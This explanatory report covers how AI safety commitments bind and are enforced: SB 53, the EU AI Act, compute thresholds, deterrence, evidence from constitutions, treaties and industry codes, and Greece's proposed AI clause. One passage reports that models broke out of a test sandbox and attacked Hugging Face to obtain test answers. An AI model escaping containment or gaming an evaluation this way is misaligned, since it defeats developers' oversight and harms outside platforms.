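# National and constitutional charters on AI research: what they require and how they have been enforced

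## Kinds of written commitment and what makes one binding

Governments have written promises about AI safety into constitutional proposals, statutes, executive orders, national strategies and charters, and have obtained others from the companies that build AI. A typical promise is that "safety research is prioritised over the capability race". The capability race is the competition among companies and states to build more powerful AI first. Whether the sentence binds anyone depends partly on its grammar, which leaves out who must do the prioritising, and partly on the document it appears in.

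A written commitment is binding when it names who owes the duty, provides a way to check whether they have kept it, and sets a consequence if they have not. Much official activity on AI creates no such commitment. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a running tally, covered 68 countries by May 2026 and lists seminars, inquiries and unpassed bills alongside enacted laws.

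### The same sentence in six documents

| Document | Who writes it | Who can repeal it, and how easily | Can a court apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A parliament or constituent assembly, often with a referendum | The same bodies, usually by a supermajority, repeated votes or a referendum | Yes, if the clause is justiciable, meaning that a judge can decide a case on it |
| Statute | The legislature | A later legislature, usually by simple majority | Yes, where it creates duties and lets someone sue |
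| Executive order | A president or other head of the executive | The next holder of the office, by signature | Sometimes; it reaches companies only through powers that other law supplies |
| National strategy | The government or a ministry | Any government, by publishing a new one or ignoring the old | Hardly ever |
| Charter | A government, a parliament or an appointed panel | Depends on its legal form | Only if it is itself law or another law gives it force |
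| Company pledge to a government | The company, often in wording agreed with officials | The company, at will | Not as a pledge, though other law, such as the law on deceiving customers, may apply |

In a constitution the sentence would outrank every ordinary statute, and the legislature would be the first body to feel it. California has a working example of such pressure, on a different subject. Its constitution protects public access to official records, and lawmakers who limit that access must give their reasons in the statute itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, keeps companies' reports of AI incidents out of the public record. The act therefore closes with a formal finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The constitutional clause demands one identifiable act at one identifiable moment,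 so the lawmakers knew what to do. A bare statement that safety research comes first contains no such instruction, and the same doubt hangs over the clause on AI put forward in Greece. (The "constitutions" that AI companies write to shape a model's behaviour are a different thing altogether: they guide training and have no place in any state's law.)

Whether a statutory provision is binding depends as much on where it appears in the statute as on the statute's legal rank. SB 53 opens with findings, including that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Nobody can sue a company under that finding. The duties begin in the next section of the act, and a priority for safety research placed among the findings would be equally unenforceable. Even an operative section may have no effect until a condition is met. The act provides for a consortium to plan a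 public computing cluster, CalCompute, but that section takes effect only if the legislature funds it. In rank, SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and it overrides city and county rules on the same risks adopted since the start of 2025.

Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

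A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms is part of its constitution, while other charters are statements of principle that no court can apply. A group of government agencies issued China's main rules on generative AI, which have been in force since August 2023. The IPU points out that these rules are not a formal act of the legislature.

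The real commitment most similar to the opening sentence is a company pledge. The seventh item in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023, is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems". The explanation beneath it commits the companies "generally" to advancing safety research and empowering their safety teams. It sets no amount or date and does not rank safety research against anything else. The companies stated that they intended the pledges to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

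A voluntary pledge can become legally binding, however. Leading developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. The developers still choose most of the content. An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

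### Four questions to put to any text

The wording of a commitment is a better guide to whether it is binding than its title or rank, neither of which settles the matter. The main questions are who owes the duty, what exactly they owe, who can check, and what follows a breach. SB 53's duty to report incidents by a deadline covers these points fairly fully, though with some gaps.

The duty applies to every "frontier developer", roughly anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general AI model using more than a set amount of computation. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on computing providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS.

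The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's own internal use of the model. A judge can more easily decide whether a report was late than whether an event was a "critical safety incident".

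In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They had then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with each part of the statutory definition. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so they ruled those out. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls, that it do so outside an evaluation designed to provoke the deception, and that it do so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two requirements were arguable and the last was the most difficult to meet. According to Mission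 Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, which would mean that the 15-day reporting period never began.

The act's weak point is checking compliance. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers send, but the act provides no routine inspections to find what they fail to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objected that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design more generously, as one in which companies disclose evidence and public bodies verify it. The act helps with verification by protecting employees who work on these risks when they report a danger or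 a violation, and by forbidding materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it requires no outside audit, and ARI's description better fits the duty to report incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

The European Union's AI Act, a statute that applies directly in all member states, has more means of enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, which also has secure channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Enforcement can lead to fines.

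A California court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only in a suit brought by the Attorney General. The penalty clause applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that misses the deadline still breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

The same questions can be asked of a typical line from a national AI strategy: "The government will promote trustworthy AI." The duty falls on the government as a whole, so in practice no particular ministry is responsible. The government only has to "promote", and a conference or a small grant would count. An audit office or a parliamentary committee could investigate, but without a definition of "trustworthy" it would have nothing to measure against. If anyone could identify a breach, the consequence would be awkward questions in parliament.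 A strategy that named a ministry, a sum and a date would be much better, but a court would still have nothing to apply.

The sentence about safety research has much the same problem, and putting it in a statute would not fix it. It would have to be rewritten, for instance to require each large developer to devote a fixed share of its computation to safety research and to report that share to a regulator with power to inspect the records. People could still dispute the share or the definition of safety research, but they would be disputing specific terms.

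### From research to release

A duty also has to apply to some stage of AI work. Research is the search for new methods through experiments that may not lead to a product. Development is the design, training and testing of a particular model. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, before or without releasing it. Release makes the model available to others.

The stages overlap more than they appear to in the list. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors, so that internal deployment of one model is part of the research for the next. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. A rule that takes effect at release therefore doesn't cover the internal use and research that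 come before it.

California's SB 53 imposes duties at several stages of a model's development. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. But a company can qualify as a frontier developer as soon as it begins training, and a large developer's framework must cover the theft of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. A large developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The White House pledges set a later threshold, with companies promising a detailed regime of adversarial testing for "all major public releases".

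### Why laws count computation

To specify which models a duty covers, legislators need a test that a company can apply to its own models, preferably before it finishes building them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that measures above a fixed value gets extra scrutiny. For AI, the usual measure is training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

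A common approximation for a standard language model is

training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens comes to about 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would take about 116 days to get there. They would pass 10²⁵ in under twelve.

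*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main reasons for using training compute as a first filter. It correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider then has extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Order 14110 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 uses the same number and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

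The tenfold difference between the thresholds changes how many models a law covers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ at the time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the leading models would go from the lower threshold to the higher one in about twenty months.

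A fixed compute threshold can also miss models it is meant to cover. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that a law relying on 10²⁶ alone may overlook strong models. He also blamed reliance on that threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, whereas Arnold and Llerena attributed the gap to the definition of an incident. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

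The investor David Sacks objected in October, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that a federal bill with the lower computation threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Kumar and Manning's forecast gives his objection some support. But a legislature can lower the threshold and still spare small firms if it keeps a second test. California, for example, applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

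Lowering the training-compute threshold does not address computation used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the European nor the former American threshold covers it, and illustrates how a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by sampling many answers or reasoning at greater length. Verification is also incomplete. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the European nor the American regime had set up an independent technical way to confirm the figures developers report, whatever checks outsiders could perform in principle.

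Both the EU and California left room to revise their thresholds. The AI Act allows updates but sets no formula for them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. The legislature would still have to enact any changes.

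## Why written commitments might or might not change behaviour

Even when a duty specifies who is responsible, provides for inspection and carries a fine, the company that owes it may behave exactly as it would have anyway. A sceptic about written AI commitments expects this to be the normal outcome, at least for promises about safety work. The sceptic's argument has five steps.

1. The promised safety work is costly.
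2. People outside the company cannot see whether it has done the work.
3. Nobody can punish the company for leaving the work out.
4. Rivals that skip the work gain ground on any company that does it.
5. So the written promise changes nothing.

The sceptic's argument does not depend on executives being cynical. If the head of a laboratory sincerely wants the work done and pays for it, the laboratory would have done it without a promise, so the text made no difference. But the sceptic must assume that putting a promise in writing does not change the company's costs, gains or wishes, and the best objections are to this assumption.

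The main objection to the argument about cost is that keeping a commitment can help a company's reputation. Customers, investors and recruits may reward a company they trust, and a company may lose more by breaking a public promise than by never making one. But companies in the same industry often share a reputation. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes how the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, damaged the reputation of every American chemical maker. Polls showed that people hardly distinguished one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant. When a reputation is shared in this way, a careful firm bears the expense of its own care, but careless firms also benefit.

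Staff know whether a promised test took place, even if outsiders do not. A written promise gives engineers something to quote to their managers and, if that fails, to a regulator or a reporter. This works only if the promise is specific enough for staff to tell when it has been broken. If a company promised to "prioritise" safety research, an engineer who thinks it spent too little has no evidence of a breach.

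A court that cannot enforce a company's promise can sometimes penalise the company for lying about whether it kept it. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk works this way, and so does the law on deceiving customers. But lawyers can easily guard against this by drafting the promise so vaguely that no later statement about it could be false.

A shared standard can change the behaviour of companies that would test for longer if their competitors did the same. These companies skip the extra testing only because they fear falling behind, and the standard removes that fear, provided each company can tell that the others are following it. A company that wants the lead does not have the same reason to hold back, because its head start is largest when its competitors are waiting.

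Legislators may use the text of a promise in a later law even if the promise changed nothing in its first year, as they did with voluntary safety frameworks in California. Companies that expect such a law may start to comply early. They may also make weak promises in the hope that legislators will enact the weak version, or nothing at all.

### The deterrence condition

A simple inequality from the economics of law-breaking brings most of these objections together. A company that cares only about money will keep a commitment when

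p × F > g

where g is what the company gains by breaking it, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that somebody detects the breach and a penalty follows. The product p × F is the expected penalty.

A hypothetical AI company has promised to run a round of safety tests. Skipping them would save it $10 million in wages and computing. It would also keep $30 million in business that it would otherwise lose to rivals who skip their own tests and release sooner, so skipping would be worth $40 million in total. These figures and those below are invented.

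| Regime | Chance of detection and punishment | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does skipping the tests pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fine, frequent inspection | 80% | $60 million | $48 million | No |
| Larger fine, occasional inspection | 50% | $100 million | $50 million | No |
| Very large fine, rare detection | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | Yes |

The billion-dollar fine does not deter the company because it will almost certainly never have to pay. The fine would deter it only if the chance of punishment rose above 4%. The 2% might be the product of a 10% chance that anyone finds out and a 20% chance that the authorities then bring a case and win. If protected whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 25%, the combined chance would be 5%, the expected penalty would be $50 million, and the same fine would deter the company.

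Reputation also affects the expected penalty, because customers can leave as soon as a breach becomes public, without waiting for a court. If that would cost the company $300 million, a 10% chance of discovery adds $30 million to the expected penalty, enough to make compliance the better choice in the last case in the table. A purely voluntary pledge would carry only that $30 million penalty, which is too little to deter a breach in this case. A shared standard lowers g instead. If rivals actually run their tests, the company no longer loses $30 million of business by running its own, and g falls to $10 million.

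The chance of detection therefore matters more than the stated fine, because it multiplies every penalty, legal or not. But a high chance of detection does not make up for a trivial fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a $40 million gain even if discovery were certain, unless a court counted more than forty violations. The model also depends on executives knowing p and thinking about it, which is doubtful.

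### What counts as an effect

The counterfactual effect of a commitment is the difference between what a party does after making it and what the same party would have done over the same period without it:

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

Y₁ is the conduct that people can observe. Nobody can observe Y₀, so researchers have to estimate it.

Whether a company kept a promise does not show how much the promise changed its behaviour. Suppose one company promises to devote 5% of its computation to safety research and does so, but had already planned to. The promise has no effect. Another company promises 20% and reaches only 12%, but would have devoted 5% without the promise, so the effect is seven percentage points. Kept promises are especially weak evidence when companies choose what to promise, since the safest promise is to do what is already in the budget. Comparing the same company before and after a promise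 is not much better, because its rivals, its technology and the law also change in the meantime.

The usual way to test whether a written commitment changed behaviour is to compare the parties that made it with similar parties that did not. There are too few frontier AI developers, with too short a history, for a good comparison. Constitutions, treaties and industrial codes are more numerous and have existed for longer.

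### Constitutional rights and the groups that defend them

In "Sham Constitutions", the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg measured how far countries fell short of the rights promised in their constitutions. According to a 2012 post on the constitutional-law blog I-CONnect, *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"*, they scored countries on personal integrity rights, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Countries that promised a wide range of rights and failed to uphold them got the lowest scores. Sudan came last, with Zimbabwe close by. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although one of its own law lecturers had just called its constitution a farce.

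The ranking measures compliance and is a poor guide to whether constitutional rights change behaviour. A government that promises almost nothing scores fairly well however it behaves, and a low-scoring one could improve its score by deleting rights without treating anyone better. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt add that Law and Versteeg had to draw on five sources to measure actual practice, which makes scores for different rights hard to compare. The database built by Gutmann and colleagues covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and takes all its information on practice from one source. It shows that democracies comply more than other states and military dictatorships least. They also find higher compliance where the constitution allows a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating it. This is consistent with the deterrence condition, although countries willing to adopt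 such a clause may have been more law-abiding to begin with.

In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tried to estimate how adopting six political rights in a constitution affects whether governments respect them. Because countries that adopt a right may already respect it, they used the record of constitutional adoptions since 1946 to estimate each country's general preference for constitutional rights in each year, and compared countries that were about equally likely to adopt a given right. Only "organizational" rights, notably the rights to form unions and political parties, were associated with better practice, while individual rights were not.

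Versteeg's explanation for why some constitutional rights are upheld better than others is that organisations have both a reason and the means to defend the rights they depend on. In the University of Virginia interview *Do Constitutional Rights Matter?*, she gives the example of Russia after the Soviet Union. Smaller religious groups, whose rights the constitution protected, resisted restrictions, and the government failed several times before passing comprehensive legislation against them in 2016. Free speech, by contrast, declined almost at once. Bans on torture protect people who mostly have no organisation to defend them, and only 12.3% of countries with a constitutional ban fully uphold it.

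The matching cannot rule out every alternative explanation. A strong union movement might both win a constitutional clause and protect unions in practice, so the clause would be wrongly credited with the movement's effect. Still, the finding suggests asking which organised group would lose something if an AI commitment lapsed. For a commitment that "safety research comes first", there is often no such group. The closest is perhaps the company's own safety team, which the company can dissolve.

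Adding more promises may even weaken the existing ones. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, followed 96 adoptions of new constitutions. Countries whose constitutions were in the top quarter for number of rights later had human-rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. A government with a long list can fulfil the rights it prefers and cite them against the others, as Russia's did when it invoked religion, the family and human dignity to restrict speech. More than 4,000 Chileans surveyed before their 2022 referendum did not see this trade-off.

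Chilton and Versteeg concede that they cannot definitively establish causation. *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, their earlier post on the blog Summary, Judgment, gave a reason for caution. Young countries tend to have long lists of rights and poor records, but the rights may still be improving those records. The later study partly addresses this concern by following each country over time. If the mechanism is real, a national AI charter that lists safety alongside innovation and competitiveness would let a government cite some principle for almost anything it did.

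### Treaties that relieve the pressure to change

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, distinguished whether countries comply with treaties from whether treaties change their behaviour. She gathered records for 166 nations over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair and public trials, civil liberty and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, but breaches were common. After she controlled for other influences, such as economic development, war and the level of democracy, ratification was not reliably associated with better practice for any treaty, and it seemed to be associated with worse practice for several. The exception was full democracies, where she found some evidence of improvement.

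Hathaway took seriously the possibility that ratification sometimes does harm, but she did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be readier to sign, and observers may learn more about abuses in countries that have signed. She suggested that harm could arise because a treaty not only creates law but also lets a government announce where it stands. If other countries reward the announcement and hardly check the conduct, ratification becomes an easy way to reduce the pressure for difficult reform. Hathaway contrasts this with an International Monetary Fund rule on restricting payments abroad. Information about compliance with that rule is easy to get, and the political scientist Beth Simmons found that the rule had a significant influence on what states did.

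A promise that takes the place of regulation does harm, whereas the sceptic concludes only that promises have no effect. It is hard to tell whether the White House pledges, which were meant as a stopgap, brought regulation nearer or helped to postpone it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Hathaway's method could have missed some benefits. If a treaty raises standards everywhere, including in countries that never joined, comparing members with non-members will not detect the improvement. Activists may also need decades to make use of a government's signature. In *Justice Lost*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui read the later evidence as increasingly showing that the treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies, or where civil society is strong. The treaties may have the least effect on the worst abusers, who were their targets from the beginning.

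### An industry code without sanctions

The closest parallel to AI companies' pledges is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association launched in 1989, partly to restore the industry's reputation after Bhopal. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Firms had to set up certain processes, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress. AI developers similarly choose most of what goes into their safety frameworks. When King and Lenox wrote about the program, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

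King and Lenox used federal emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. Firms that were dirty for their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than other firms.

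Over the same ten years, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. A typical member could have truthfully reported large cuts since joining, and without a comparison group the programme would have looked like a success. However, non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to them. If so, the programme contributed to non-members' improvement, and comparing members with non-members understates its benefit.

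Later studies found different effects on pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the kind of firm that chooses to join. It found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, also by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), found that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different method, which matched similar plants, put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100. Both methods found that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

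The difference may be because an accident damages the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. King and Lenox had noted that a code can spread good practice when the practice is also profitable for the firm. By that reasoning, an AI company would be more likely to keep a promise to look for faults that would embarrass it in front of customers than a promise to study harms to society.

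Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005, addressing the criticism that nobody checked compliance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 facilities. An auditor may confirm that a firm has the required procedures even though its emissions have not fallen. And if a bad audit has few consequences, better detection does little to deter violations.

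King's later summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), says that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation. The nuclear industry had both. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's judgement that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body set up by American nuclear operators, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. It also had few members, and government regulation reduced competition among them. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete hard, so they have much more to gain from skipping the work their commitments require.

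## Constitutional clauses on AI and what courts can do with them

In May 2026 the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, proposed adding a clause on AI to the country's constitution. The Associated Press report *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, published in The Star, translates its opening as "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". Mitsotakis's centre-right party, New Democracy, submitted the clause to parliament on 2 June with several dozen other amendments, according to Proto Thema's *The proposal of New Democracy for constitutional revision was submitted to Parliament* (2026).

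The official Greek text is a single sentence in New Democracy's *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση*, the explanatory report that 155 of the party's MPs signed. Its second half gives the purpose, which is to mitigate AI's risks and make use of its advantages. The Greek verb, οφείλει, means "is obliged to", so the sentence is worded as a legal duty. But it places that duty on artificial intelligence itself, which nobody can take to court, and does not mention the state, companies or researchers.

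New Democracy defends short clauses in general, arguing in its report that a constitution is by definition an abstract text and that detailed provisions do not belong in it. Yet the party was exact about other subjects in the same package, which would require at least twenty days between the calling of a referendum and the vote, and would limit the president to one six-year term.

### Two parliaments and 180 votes

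Amending the Greek constitution takes two successive parliaments, with a general election between them. The first decides which provisions need revision, in two votes at least a month apart. The second settles the new wording. Each change needs at least 180 of the 300 votes in one parliament and at least 151 in the other, in either order, as the Greek news site The Press Project explains.

On 27 July the AI clause, now numbered as new Article 5B, received 161 votes in favour and 94 against, while 39 MPs answered "present". In the second vote, on 16 September, the figures were 161, 95 and 37, according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). No provision in the package reached 180 votes in either vote. All go forward to the next parliament, where each will need 180.

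These numbers are weak evidence of what MPs thought of the AI clause. In July the clauses on property and on housing received the same tally, 161 to 94 with 39 present. Most provisions got between 158 and 161 votes, which Skai.gr's *Χωρίς συναίνεση η πρώτη ψηφοφορία για τη Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) attributes to the government's majority and a few independents. The left-wing party SYRIZA had told the revision committee that it would not consent and that the government was exploiting the whole process, as enikos.gr's *Επιτροπή Αναθεώρησης Συντάγματος* (2026) reported. The centre-left PASOK used the same session to propose changes to the neighbouring articles, including a right of access to public documents. The commentator Παλλήκαρης (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, complained that parliament had rushed its debate on the AI clause and that hardly anyone had noticed.

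The clause still has a reasonable chance. It fell 19 votes short of 180, and 37 MPs answered "present". Skai.gr points out that "present" in this procedure means taking no position for now, and it sees room for agreement on at least 15 provisions that drew 36 to 40 such answers. But the next parliament will have different members. The current one was elected in June 2023 for up to four years, so its successor should be sitting by the summer of 2027.

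That parliament will have to decide during its first session, and it can change the sentence, because the current parliament approved only a need for revision and a proposed direction. In 2019 a newly elected majority rewrote the rules for choosing the president in a way the outgoing majority had not intended. Any government will probably need opposition votes to reach 180, so opposition parties could ask for a clearer duty or a named regulator in exchange.

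### Goals and enforceable rules

Constitutional lawyers call a provision programmatic when it sets a goal for the state and leaves the legislature to decide how and when to pursue it. *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, the Constitute Project's English text, contains both programmatic and justiciable provisions. Article 21 makes housing for the homeless an object of "special State care". A homeless person cannot easily use it to get a court order for a flat, because the article does not specify what care the state owes or by when.

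Article 10, by contrast, requires a public authority to answer a request for documents within 60 days and to pay the applicant if it fails to do so. Article 9A, on personal data, is less exact but still usable. It gives everyone a right to protection from the collection and use of their data, and it entrusts that protection to an independent authority. Both articles identify who can complain and who must respond. The AI clause identifies neither, so it is much closer to the article on housing.

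Programmatic provisions can still affect cases. A judge may use one to interpret an ambiguous statute, or to uphold a law that restricts some other right to pursue the constitutional goal. Greek courts must also refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution, which can happen when the statute contradicts a sufficiently clear goal.

Greek judges have enforced a broad constitutional clause before. Article 24 obliges the state to protect the environment, and from 1994 onwards the Council of State, the supreme administrative court, repeatedly annulled official approvals for a project to divert the river Acheloos. These rulings began before parliament amended the article in 2001 to describe environmental protection as "a right of every person". A defender of the AI clause could reasonably hope that courts will enforce it too. But the Acheloos judges had an official approval to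 annul, and environmental legislation that specified what kind of study officials should have made. There may be no approval to annul when an AI model is trained, and the constitution would not provide a list of tests.

Constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the state, and they bind companies only indirectly, through statutes and the way courts interpret them. Some constitutions go further. Article 25 of the Greek constitution extends constitutional rights to relations between individuals "to which they are appropriate", so a claimant can in some cases rely on a constitutional right against a company. Because the AI clause as drafted does not give anyone a right, Article 25 does not extend it to companies.

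### A laboratory that skips its safety tests

Suppose the next parliament adopts the sentence unchanged, and a private laboratory in Athens then trains a very powerful model without testing it for dangerous abilities. The laboratory has not released the model, and nobody has been hurt. A resident of Athens, alarmed by a newspaper report, wants a court to intervene.

| Whom the resident could sue | Legal argument | Main obstacle | Possible remedy |
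|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | It threatens an existing right, such as the right to life or health, which the court should interpret in the light of the AI clause | Showing a threat to the resident personally | An order to stop the threatening conduct; damages if harm has occurred |
| A ministry that approved or funded the project | It ignored the constitutional aim of mitigating AI's risks | There has to be an official decision to attack | Annulment of the decision |
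| The state, for failing to require tests | The clause obliged it to legislate | Greek courts do not order parliament to pass a law | At most damages, if officials breached a specific duty and caused harm |

Article 20 entitles every person to court protection for "his rights or interests", so the resident must first identify a right or interest of their own. General concern about AI would probably not be enough. In the suit against the laboratory, the resident would also have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the best evidence of that would come from tests the laboratory never ran.

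If the laboratory had used the resident's personal data for training, the case would be much easier. Article 9A and European data protection law would give the resident a right, a regulator and remedies, but those remedies would concern the data. A court could order the laboratory to delete the resident's records without requiring it to test the model.

The suit against a ministry looks most like the Acheloos cases and is perhaps the most promising. If officials had given the laboratory a grant or a permit for its data centre without considering the model's risks, the Council of State might annul their decision. A laboratory that funds itself and rents computers abroad would need neither a grant nor a permit, so the court would have no such decision to annul.

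The laboratory would have good counterarguments. It could cite the second half of the AI clause, under which society should also benefit from AI, and the constitution's protection of research. It could add that Article 25 requires any restriction of its rights to be proportionate and to have a basis in the constitution or a statute. A judge who wanted to order tests would have to decide which dangers to test for, how thoroughly, and who should do it. Most judges would leave those decisions to the legislature, so the resident would very probably lose.

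The clause would be more useful if parliament had already passed a testing law and the laboratory challenged it in court. The government could then defend the law as a way of carrying out Article 5B, which would make it harder to argue that the restriction served no constitutional purpose. Under another part of New Democracy's package, the president, the prime minister or a majority of parliament could refer a newly passed bill to the Supreme Special Court before it took effect, and the court's ruling on its constitutionality would bind all other courts. The laboratory could still cite the clause's reference to AI's advantages, so Article 5B alone would not decide the case.

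EU law also limits what the clause could achieve. It takes precedence over conflicting national law, and a Greek testing law that went beyond the AI Act might conflict with the Act. In July 2026, the month of the first vote on Article 5B, a parliamentary committee held four sittings on an ordinary bill to implement the Act, according to the Hellenic Parliament's *Έκθεση της Διαρκούς Επιτροπής Δημόσιας Διοίκησης, Δημόσιας Τάξης και Δικαιοσύνης* (2026). A Greek official would look to that kind of bill for powers to inspect or punish. Whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model depends on the Act's research exemptions.

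### Hollow symbolism or a long-term guardrail

Konstantinos Komaitis, a digital policy specialist at the Atlantic Council, warned in the newspaper To Vima that mentioning AI in the constitution could be "hollow symbolism". He argues that constitutions exist to limit power, which officials increasingly exercise through automated systems that help to decide who receives welfare, whom the tax office investigates and where the police go. In his view, a general statement about AI does not restore the constitutional protection that people lose when they cannot understand such decisions or appeal against them.

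Komaitis asks for enforceable duties instead. Komaitis argues that people should be able to challenge automated decisions that affect them, and that a human should remain legally responsible for those decisions. Independent bodies should be able to audit the systems the state uses. The state should act against algorithmic bias before it does harm, and human judgement should prevail in decisions that can alter someone's life. Courts could enforce most of these duties. For example, a woman who lost her benefits because of an algorithm would know which agency to sue, and a judge could order the agency to reconsider her case.

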